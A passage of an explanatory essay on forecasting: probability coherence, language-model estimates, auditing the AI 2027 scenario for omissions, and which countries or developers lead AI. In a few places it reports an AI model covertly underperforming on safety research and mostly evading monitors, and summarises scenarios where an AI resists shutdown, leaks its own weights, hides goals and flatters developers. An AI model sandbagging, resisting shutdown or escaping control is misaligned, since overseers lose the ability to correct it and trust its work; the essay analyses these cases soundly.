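| Sum of these three | 0.46% | 4.55% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Natural pathogens and non-human causes such as asteroids add less than 0.02 points to either sum. Each group's total is therefore larger than the sum of its named causes, the reverse of what subadditivity would produce. If the figures are taken literally, causes that the tournament didn't name account for about half of the superforecasters' total risk and about a quarter of the experts'.

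If the median total risk is higher than the sum of the medians for each cause, that doesn't necessarily mean forecasters left room for unnamed causes, because medians don't have to add up even when every forecaster is coherent. Suppose three forecasters each put total risk at 3%, but one assigns all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to pathogens. The median for each cause is zero and the median total is 3%, even though none of them assigned any risk to an unnamed cause.

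The medians for the separate causes can also sum to more than the total. If each of the three gives 2% to two causes and 0% to the third, and each leaves out a different one, every cause has a median of 2%. The medians then sum to 6%, although each person's total is 4%. The experts' column has a further problem because specialists in each cause gave the figures for that cause, while experts in general gave the total.

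The tournament's results for catastrophes, meaning events that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, show how unreliable the comparison is. The experts' median estimates were 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons. These add up to 20%, which was also their median for a catastrophe of any kind, so including pandemics would push the sum above the total. The experts could still be coherent, because more than one catastrophe can happen in a century.

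A sound comparison would subtract each person's figures for the named causes from that person's total, allowing for overlap between causes, and then summarize the differences. Subtracting the means is also sound if the same people answered every question and the causes are mutually exclusive.

The same caution applies to the 30% left over in the LEAP experts' June 2026 forecast of AI's impact by 2040. That figure is exact only if the published probabilities are means of complete answers, and approximate if they are medians.

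### Repeated estimates from language models

Language models are convenient for testing these methods because they can answer the same question hundreds of times. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four mostly small models problems in which exactly one of three options had to be true and the correct probability was known. The models answered in three ways, and Jhang then rescaled all the answers to total 100%.

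| How the model answered | Average total before rescaling | Average error before rescaling | Average error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, with an instruction to total 100% | 102.6% | 9.1 points | 8.7 points |
| Together, without that instruction | 101.1% | 7.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Each option in a separate call | 100.3% | 8.4 points | 7.0 points |

Telling the models to make their probabilities total 100% didn't make them do so, and it gave the largest error. Rescaling helped most with the separate answers. Their average total was already close to 100%, so the totals that were too high must have roughly balanced those that were too low. Rescaling is good at correcting such scattered errors, but it can't correct a bias towards whichever side has more parts. The experiment didn't test for that bias, because it treated all three options equally.

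Jhang also tested whether a model does better when it gives five weighted estimates in one reply instead of a single estimate. On problems about updating a probability on new evidence, the average error rose from 5.1 points to 10.5. On problems about combining the rates of two groups, it fell from 7.9 points to 2.1, although one model accounted for most of that improvement. Having the models work through the arithmetic reduced the error to under one point on both. The model generates each estimate with the earlier ones already in its context, so five estimates in one reply aren't like forecasts from five people.

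Separate conversations have the opposite weakness. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used real forecasting questions to test whether models' answers followed three rules: probabilities for a complete set of outcomes must total 100%, a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one inside it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question had its own conversation, models failed in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one of 30.

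A forecaster could use both methods to estimate the probability of "other". Probabilities given in one chat will probably add up to 100%, but the model may simply assign "other" whatever is left over. Using separate chats shows the probability it assigns to "other" when the answers don't have to add up.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against a model's probabilities. This profit equals the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent, where a correction's size is the largest change to any one probability. Across 15 models forecasting stock returns, average incoherence ranged from 0.2 to 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase incoherence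 tenfold, and adding a real headline about the company also increased it. A detailed description of the remainder could therefore make a model's probabilities less coherent even if it contains no useful information.

Some researchers want to repair incoherent forecasts by going back to the reasons behind them. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts are inconsistent because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Setting both to 45% would fix the inconsistency, but a forecaster who reads the reasoning may find that one number relies on an outdated poll. For the remainder, the forecaster would ask why "Xiaomi" got 6% and "anyone still unnamed" got 9% before shrinking both by the same proportion.

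## Auditing an AI scenario for what it omits

The experts Tetlock studied gave less coherent probability estimates after working through branching stories about Canada's future. AI forecasters often write one much longer story and attach no probabilities to it, so readers can't check whether the probabilities add up. Readers can still ask how much the conclusion depends on the story's details and compare the story with what has happened since.

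### What a detailed story is for

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, one of the best-known AI scenarios. Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted the story to run forwards, as reality does, whereas most storytellers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it.

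Kokotajlo gave several reasons for writing scenarios as detailed stories in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). Writing out a possibility in full can show that it is more plausible than it seemed, or that it has plot holes nobody can fix. People who argue about abstractions such as "fast takeoff" often misunderstand each other, and two concrete stories make it easier to see where they disagree. A story can also raise new questions. Kokotajlo only thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings when his story reached a year in which huge numbers of people were talking to them.

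Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method for *AI 2027*, drawing on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which humans lose control, and a "slowdown" ending, in which they keep it.

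Each detail added to a story can only lower the probability that the whole story is true, because the detail might be wrong. Kokotajlo accepts this, but people often find a more detailed story more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion was only one of the ways relations could have collapsed. The invasion gave them a cause to picture. *AI 2027* gives a cause for nearly everything that happens in it, so readers may overestimate its probability in the same way.

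### From the path to the conclusion

Suppose a scenario has twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole path has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. That isn't a good reason to dismiss the scenario, because few readers care whether all twenty steps occur. They care about a conclusion, for example that AI will surpass people at all tasks by 2030, and the world could reach it by other routes. If the conclusion is certain on the path and holds in 40% of other futures, its probability is

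0.12 + 0.88 × 0.40 = 47%.

About three-quarters of that 47% comes from futures the author didn't describe. The conclusion's probability would be 21% if it held in 10% of those futures, and 82% if it held in 80% of them. Changing the probabilities of the steps has less effect. Raising every step from 90% to 95% triples the probability of the path, to 36%, but raises the probability of the conclusion only from 47% to 62%.

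The 40% is the hard number to estimate. One way is to ask, for each step, what would happen to the conclusion if that step failed. Many steps turn out to be detail the conclusion doesn't need. If it needs only five of the twenty, and those five are enough to produce it, its probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In *AI 2027*, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but it does depend on the claim that AI will greatly speed up AI research.

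Max Harms, writing on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but not on its behalf, goes through the AI 2027 scenario month by month in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Harms expects no clear front-runner, no sudden awakening in China, worse security and much more public confusion. Yet Harms agrees with the scenario about the danger and thinks loss of human control is most likely to come in 2028, a few months later than in AI 2027. Harms therefore reaches much the same conclusion while disagreeing with many of the steps. But Harms also expects AI to improve itself quickly, so this agreement is little evidence about futures in which it doesn't.

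### The record of the 2021 scenario

*What 2026 Looks Like* predicted technology very well. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering (now called chain of thought), and then agents that work in teams. In the story, AI revenue covers the cost of $100 million training runs in 2023, and the United States restricts chip exports to China in 2024, although the real restrictions came in 2022.

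Kokotajlo told Collier that several of the story's predictions were wrong. New chip factories did not end the chip shortage in 2024. AI propaganda did not flood the internet or split it into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. AI assistants did not become companions for playing video games, because processing video is expensive and would have brought in little revenue. Some predictions were too cautious. The story predicted that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots in 2026, and Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions.

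In 2025 an outside reader graded 35 of the essay's statements about 2022 to 2024, spending about an hour and relying mostly on intuition:

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All years | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom row is the sum of the yearly rows. The grader's own reported totals were 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong, which with the 19 correct add up to 33 rather than 35.

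A score of 54% is impressive for statements this specific, made before most people had talked to an AI. The decline from year to year is expected, because each year's history assumes that the previous one was right. The total depends on what counts as a statement. A language model that the grader used to search the same text found two predictions the grader had missed.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) observes that the technical forecasts held up while most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will now have more influence on how AI develops, so a good record on technical forecasts is becoming a weaker reason to trust the next scenario.

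A grader working in December might give partial credit even to the propaganda prediction, which Kokotajlo gave almost none earlier in the year. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). But some of these ads only used AI in place of stock footage, and the internet hasn't split into the separate systems that Kokotajlo described.

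### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the story. The plain average was 75% of the predicted pace, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. To keep that one subject from dominating, the project averaged within categories first, which gave an overall figure of about 65%.

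The individual results vary widely. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, although the top American company was at most two months ahead of its closest rivals.

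By August the estimate had risen to 70% to 90% of the story's pace, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain part of the rise. They also recorded a clear miss in the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", where the Chinese government begins to nationalize AI research. They saw no sign that this had happened.

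The authors use the pace to adjust their forecast. They write a trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it or taking a different course, and then speed the story up or slow it down. At 65% of the original pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This is a sensible way to correct the dates, but the adjusted story has the same events in the same order. A war or a new law affects the calculation only if it changes something the authors measure, such as revenue or computing power.

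### Interruptions

Harms calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and blames the method. Authors who keep asking what is most likely to happen next will commit the planning fallacy, which is scheduling a project as if every stage will go normally. In reality, a president might impose tariffs on chips, a war might begin, or a crucial chief executive might turn out to be a criminal. Each of these is improbable, so adding any one to the scenario would make it less likely to come true. But if twenty such events each have a 5% chance, at least one will probably happen.

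The authors mostly agree. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. A mode and a median can be far apart. If 2027 has a 20% chance and each of the next eight years has 10%, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, described the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least as fast.

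Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead also adjust their forecasts for things their models leave out. Lifland's earlier model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder. Lifland moved this to 2030 to allow for unknown unknowns, and now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. In the August update, the model gave a 70% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60%. (An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.) One omission was already known by then. Until recently, the model had not accounted for the time needed to retrain an AI with improved methods.

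The authors also deliberately omit a slowdown imposed by governments. Since August they have forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who wants an unconditional forecast has to add the possibility of a slowdown back in. Suppose the reader gives a slowdown a 20% chance, and thinks an automated coder would then have only a 20% chance of arriving by January 2030. Halstead's 60% becomes 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%, or 52%.

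Recent surprises about AI's abilities have mostly been cases of faster progress. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), largely because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all predicted too little, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Harms thinks that surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up, which is plausible for wars and laws. But given these recent surprises, a reader who adds time for unforeseen events should also widen the range at the early end.

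### Hit rate and coverage

In all of these gradings, the grader starts from the scenario's statements and checks whether they came true. This gives the hit rate, the share of statements that were right. To measure coverage, the share of important events that the scenario contained, the grader has to start from the events.

A scenario's hit rate and coverage can differ widely. If 32 of its 40 statements come true, its hit rate is 80%, but if it contains 10 of the 50 most important events of the period, its coverage is only 20%. An author can also raise the hit rate by including safe statements. The AI Futures Project notes that the description in *AI 2027* of how companies write rules for their models' behavior was already true when the scenario came out, and calls it an easy prediction.

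A high hit rate is good evidence that an author understands the subjects the scenario covers, but weak evidence about the 88% of futures that depart from the scenario, because an event the author never considered can't count as a miss.

### An audit procedure

Measuring coverage takes four steps:

1. **Find an independent source of events.** Its authors should have had no part in the scenario. A news agency's review of the year would do. A survey built around the scenario would not, even if its questions are good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey that helps track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", so its questions are likely to have some of the same gaps as the story.
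2. **Fix the inclusion rule before opening the scenario.** The rule might be every AI story that the agency led with on at least two days. Otherwise the auditor will tend to remember events that the author got right, or the ones that make the author look foolish.
3. **Mark each event present, absent or contradicted.** An event is present if the story has the same kind of event in the same period, and contradicted if the story and the event can't both be true. Everything else is absent. Two people should do this separately and compare their marks.
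4. **Ask which absences would change the conclusion.** Every scenario leaves out most of what happens, and most of it doesn't matter.

### Ten events of 2026

The example below applies steps 3 and 4 to the 2025 and 2026 chapters of *AI 2027*. It is only an illustration. The ten events were not selected using an inclusion rule, and most come from the last few months of the year.

Several of these developments involve supply, money and law. AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of available memory-chip capacity, which is raising phone prices, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). On 3 November, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75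 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In July, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Others are about what AI did. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicit access to other models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety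 research without saying so. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved another Millennium Prize Problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours.

The last two are the AI-generated election ads and the continuing rivalry among China's AI developers. Five of those developers supplied the most-used models on OpenRouter in July.

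| Event of 2026 | Closest passage in *AI 2027* | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI breaks into the hardest test network | AI matches a top professional hacking team, early 2026 | Present |
| An AI company is worth $1.75 trillion | The leading company reaches $1 trillion | Present |
| Chinese developers remain rivals | China starts to nationalize AI research, mid-2026 | Contradicted |
| AI covertly does worse on safety research | An AI holds back on safety research, autumn 2027 | Absent |
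| AI-assisted cyberattacks rise | AI is a good hacker; China plans to steal a model | Absent |
| Voters reject data centers | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Absent |
| AI proves famous conjectures | None | Absent |
| Memory chips run short | None | Absent |
| Illinois requires audits | None | Absent |
| AI-generated ads spread in the midterms | None | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. In the story, China's companies take about a year to merge, so their rivalry in July isn't enough to settle the matter, and the mark depends on the authors' conclusion that the government's push had not begun. A more generous auditor could count the Washington protest as public opposition to AI, accept the hacking skill as covering the attacks, and allow events from the 2027 chapters, which would raise the number present from two to five. Even if someone had drawn the ten events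 at random, finding two present would be compatible with true coverage from about 3% to 56%. A useful estimate would need at least 50 events.

The fourth step is more informative, even with so few events. The conclusion to test is that AI will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years, with a serious risk that people lose control.

The memory shortage could delay this. So far phone and computer buyers have borne much of the cost, but if AI orders and supply agreements already take half of capacity, one more doubling would use all of it. Further growth would then depend on how fast new factories are built, which Kokotajlo overestimated in 2021. The local votes could also delay it if opposition spreads to enough of the places where companies want to build.

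The proofs support the opposite conclusion, because they show AI doing original research of a very high standard years before many forecasters expected it. They are weaker evidence about AI research than about mathematics, because a good idea in AI research often needs long and expensive experiments, while a computer can check each step of a proof.

In *AI 2027*, the public turns on OpenBrain in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks a memo, and the government steps in. A year of AI-assisted cyberattacks could bring that reaction forward. Alexander expected hacking to be the first AI skill to frighten people, as he wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. An author may well have considered something that the story leaves out, so auditors should read the supplements and commentary before calling an omission a blind spot.

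GPT-6 Astra's poor safety work is relevant to the risk of losing control of AI. In the story, an AI holds back on safety research to protect its own plans, and the public learns of it only through the leak. OpenAI found a drop in the quality of Astra's safety work that seemed to accompany the model's ethical doubts, and published the result itself. The real warning therefore came earlier and more openly than the fictional one, although OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

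Omitting the Illinois law matters more if the scenario unfolds more slowly. On the original schedule, superintelligence arrives before the first audits in 2028. At 65% of that pace, it arrives in mid-2029, and the audits have time to affect the outcome. The election ads and Anthropic's stock price probably don't affect the conclusion much.

### Sets of scenarios

Forecasters usually address the narrowness of a single scenario by writing several. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, offers five in *The future of AI*, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control advanced AI. In "Plateau", good data runs short and AI settles into narrow uses. In "Take-off", AI systems run whole organizations by 2030.

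A set like this is much better than a single story for testing a policy, because the reader can ask whether a plan would work in all ten endings without having to believe in any of them. It also fills some of the gaps in *AI 2027*. In one ending of "Plateau", a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model in late 2027. Hackers then use uncensored versions of it for a wave of automated attacks, similar to the real rise in attacks in autumn 2026.

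"Plateau" got the attacks right but was wrong about something more basic. In that scenario, progress has stalled by late 2026, which is when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Auditors should therefore check events against every scenario in a set, including those that already look mistaken. If they looked only for the best-fitting scenario, they would miss both what "Plateau" got right and any event missing from all five scenarios.

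How much a set of scenarios adds to a single one depends on whether they omit different events. If each of five scenarios contains 30% of important events, and their omissions are independent, together they contain about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five omit the same events, they still contain only 30%. Scenarios by one team are probably closer to the second case. *AI 2027*'s two endings are an extreme example because they share every chapter up to the branch in autumn 2027, along with everything those chapters omit.

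Scenario sets from different teams can overlap too. CFG thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, for their advice, and its "Take-off" scenario, like *AI 2027*, has AI systems that seem to tell their developers what they want to hear. Both projects may be right about this, but their agreement shouldn't count as two independent forecasts. *AI 2027* planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which is a good way to find gaps if the entrants really disagree with its forecast.

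To find what a set omits, a reader can list what all its scenarios have in common and imagine each point being false. CFG states one of these points openly, arguing that even today's AI will change society so much that there is no business-as-usual scenario. This is probably right, but a reader who gives business as usual a 5% chance won't find a scenario for it in the set. A reader can also look for outcomes that the set's two main variables don't cover. The framework doesn't prompt anyone to think of a memory shortage or a revolt against data centers, because neither is "fast" or "centralized".

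CFG gives the five scenarios no probabilities, so readers who add their own need a sixth line for "none of these". Without it, giving each scenario 20% would leave zero for a future unlike all five, as happened when the Forecasting Research Institute presented its panel's "best matching" votes as probabilities. If the sixth line should get 25%, each of the five falls from 20% to 15%.

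## Forecasting a contest between named countries and companies

Much writing about advanced AI describes a race between two contestants. Policy papers usually name the United States and China, and *AI 2027* names OpenBrain and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. Neither pair leaves room for a third contestant, so readers have to decide how likely one is. Two names are nearly enough to forecast which country will have the most capable model in 2027, but even a list of four could easily miss the developer that will lead the open-weight ranking.

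### Why the usual list is short

Training advanced models takes huge numbers of chips, and most countries have few of them. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15%, and all other countries 10%. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the best chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The project tentatively estimates that the restrictions make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

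In a single year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter limits on them, but these figures are consistent with the others. A forecaster could reasonably give all third countries together a 1% or 2% chance of having the most capable model at the end of 2027.

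The same evidence supports a short list of companies much less strongly. Google, probably the American company with the most computing power, has only about 15% of the world's total, and OpenAI has 5% to 10%. The AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek has barely 1%. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model competitive with one that OpenAI had released the month before.

The answer also depends on what counts as winning. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told TIME that people describe the race as one to deploy AI across the economy, to build robots, or to create human-like AI. A country could come second in one of these races and first in another.

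### OpenBrain, DeepCent and everyone else

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain and DeepCent to avoid singling out real companies. They knew there were other contestants. In a footnote, they list DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba "and others" as having strong projects in China, and they place OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind it. But the American rivals have little to do in the story, although they have more computing power than OpenBrain and DeepCent combined. In February 2027, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's computing power, and the other American companies together have five times DeepCent's.

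Max Harms was among the critics who objected to forecasting a single American leader. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead. They think a lead of a few months will become a large gap in capabilities once AI speeds up AI research.

Gatlen, a critic on the forum LessWrong, finds it inconsistent that DeepCent remains a serious rival about six months behind OpenBrain, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no equivalent in the story. The plot partly explains the difference, because DeepCent steals one of OpenBrain's models and gets most of China's new chips. American companies couldn't count on either advantage. But Gatlen points out that they could study OpenBrain's released models and hire its researchers, and that companies such as Google and Meta have enough political influence to resist a forced merger.

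*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later AI Futures Project scenario with more companies, notes that several real companies seem to be competing for the lead. It gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, which changes the plot considerably. The two rivals merge. The government has Elaris' AI test OpenBrain's for hidden goals, then orders OpenBrain to shut its AI down and sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. OpenBrain's AI leaks its own weights, so that any government with enough chips can run it.

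Some of these events happen because of a second change to the story, in which OpenBrain's AI now resists being shut down. But the test and the transfer of computing power both require a strong second American company. A close rival gives the government another option, whereas a reader of the original story could conclude that shutting down the leading AI means giving up the lead.

### Countries outside the pair

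In *Why America Wins*, China gathers 10% of the world's AI computing power into a single national project. All the countries outside China and the United States together hold the same share, so a coalition of them could in principle match DeepCent. But dozens of governments would have to agree to pool chips that mostly belong to private companies, and few of them could order those companies to cooperate as China's government does in the story.

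Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* predicts that middle powers will struggle to become technologically independent, but identifies some gaps that coalitions could fill. Chatham House is more optimistic about smaller countries, because products with both civilian and military uses could win them a larger share of the market. Both could be right, since a company can sell useful drone software without having the world's best language model.

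Taiwan and the Netherlands could change the outcome without building a leading model, because both main contestants want chips that depend on Taiwanese and Dutch factories. Even a good list of possible winners leaves such countries out.

Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, ask whether the contest is now between open and closed models rather than between the two countries. This framing draws attention to developers that the national one hides, but it still allows only two sides. It groups Moonshot with Mistral and OpenAI with Google, although the members of each pair compete with each other.

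### Open-weight developers and non-state groups

The 2025 post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models* complains that popular scenarios ignore or play down open models. This slightly overstates the case, because *AI 2027* mentions an open-weight model in early 2026, as one of several that have caught up with an older OpenBrain model. But that model has no further part in the story. The post argues that open models are harder to control than closed ones and available to far more people, including terrorists and governments that could never train such a model themselves.

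In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives timing as the reason for leaving out open models. In the scenario, the best open models are a year or two behind the leading companies, and AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in a year or two. By the time the leaders pass human level, open models are only somewhat better than the best models of 2025.

This argument holds only if the lag is about as long as the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts 18 months and open models are eight months behind, then when it ends they will match what the leaders had ten months into it, more than halfway through. The real lag is hard to measure. In April 2026, a US government center estimated that DeepSeek's V4, an open model, was about eight months behind the best American systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *China’s ‘open source’ AI isn’t a gift — it’s a Trojan horse*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing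 the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months. The lag could grow again if the leaders stopped releasing their best models, because others would have less to copy.

Kokotajlo replied in the post's comments that open models probably won't be good enough through 2027 to create a dangerous virus on their own, and that few groups want one. Evidence of ten groups with the motive but without the expertise would change Kokotajlo's view. By 2028, Kokotajlo thinks, superintelligent AI working for governments would probably catch such a group or limit the damage. Kokotajlo was "not confident" about this and said the authors had very little space. They had therefore considered non-state groups and judged them unimportant, but readers of the scenario can't see that judgment or attach a number to it.

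### The forecast that didn't name DeepSeek

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an influential series of essays about the path to superintelligence. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building data centers faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He thought an alliance of democracies would need a substantial lead, preferably two years rather than two months, so that it could slow down for safety when necessary.

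The chapter describes Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American companies. It mentions Baidu, Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi, but not DeepSeek, which had been releasing open models since late 2023. Seven months after the chapter was published, DeepSeek was the most discussed Chinese developer.

Aschenbrenner warned readers not to dismiss China, comparing this to dismissing Google when ChatGPT came out. He was right about the country, but the company and the method were unexpected. DeepSeek was a private company that gave its model away. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, calls this kind of miss "the right trend and the wrong protagonist". Its ten forecasts about industry scored 75%, counting partial successes as half, but its four about geopolitics scored only 38%. Four forecasts are too few to prove much, though specific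 deals and actors were also hard to predict elsewhere in the report's record.

*Situational Awareness* also predicted that open models would fall further behind closed ones. One reader who graded the essays in mid-2026 marked three predictions on track and only this one wrong, because the best open models were three to six months behind. Another reader objected that the best models were still closed. That objection has looked stronger since October, when only one open model was in Arena's top twenty. Still, open models did not drop out of contention, and expecting them to made it easy to leave their developers off the list.

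### How often a new developer takes the lead

No official history of Arena's open-weight leaders seems to exist, but *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026) lists the main ones in order. The dates below are based on that order, release dates, and the rankings from October 2025 and October 2026.

| Date | Leading open-weight model | Developer | First appearance in this record? |
|---|---|---|---|
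| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Record starts here |
| October 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | Yes |
| By mid-July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Yes |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | No |

The lead passed to another developer twice in 21 months, both times to one that had not led before in this record. The record probably omits shorter leads. In October 2025 only five points separated Z.ai from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, so any of them could have been first for a few weeks. If we count only changes of developer, each of the three leaders in the table appears once, so the Good–Turing rule would put the chance of another first-time leader at 100%, which mainly shows that three observations are too few for the rule.

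A first-time leader isn't necessarily an entrant, because forecasters may already have listed it. Alibaba would be a first-time leader in this record, but it has its own option in the 2027 question. The entrant rate therefore depends on the lists people wrote. In mid-2025, *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* gave one such list, naming four Chinese developers whose open models were ahead of Google's and Meta's.

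| List | Chinese developers named | Z.ai, leader in October 2025 | Moonshot, leader in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu | Missing | Missing |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba | Missing | Missing |
| *High Stakes*, mid-2025 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai | Listed | Listed |
| Manifold market, October 2025 | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek | Missing | Listed |

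Two of the four lists omitted Moonshot, the leader in October 2026, but those two gave examples of Chinese AI companies and weren't meant to predict this ranking. The other two were about open models, and both included Moonshot at least a year in advance. The rule of succession gives a 50% chance that the next list will miss the leader if all four lists are counted, and 25% if only the two relevant ones are. Since all four are checked against the same winner, they amount to little more than one trial, and most of each estimate comes from the imaginary observations the rule adds.

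Moonshot, the latest leader in the table, is one of the four names in the 2027 question, so "another developer" can win only if the lead changes. The lead changed twice in 21 months. If changes arrive at random at that same steady rate, the chance of at least one more in the 13 months to the end of 2027 is about 71%. Multiplying that by 25% and 50% gives a range of roughly 18% to 36% for "another developer". The earlier estimate of 30% is in the upper half of that range, which seems reasonable because the unlisted developer Xiaomi is close behind Moonshot. However, Xiaomi's newest model counts only if anyone can download its weights.

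### Chip limits and copying

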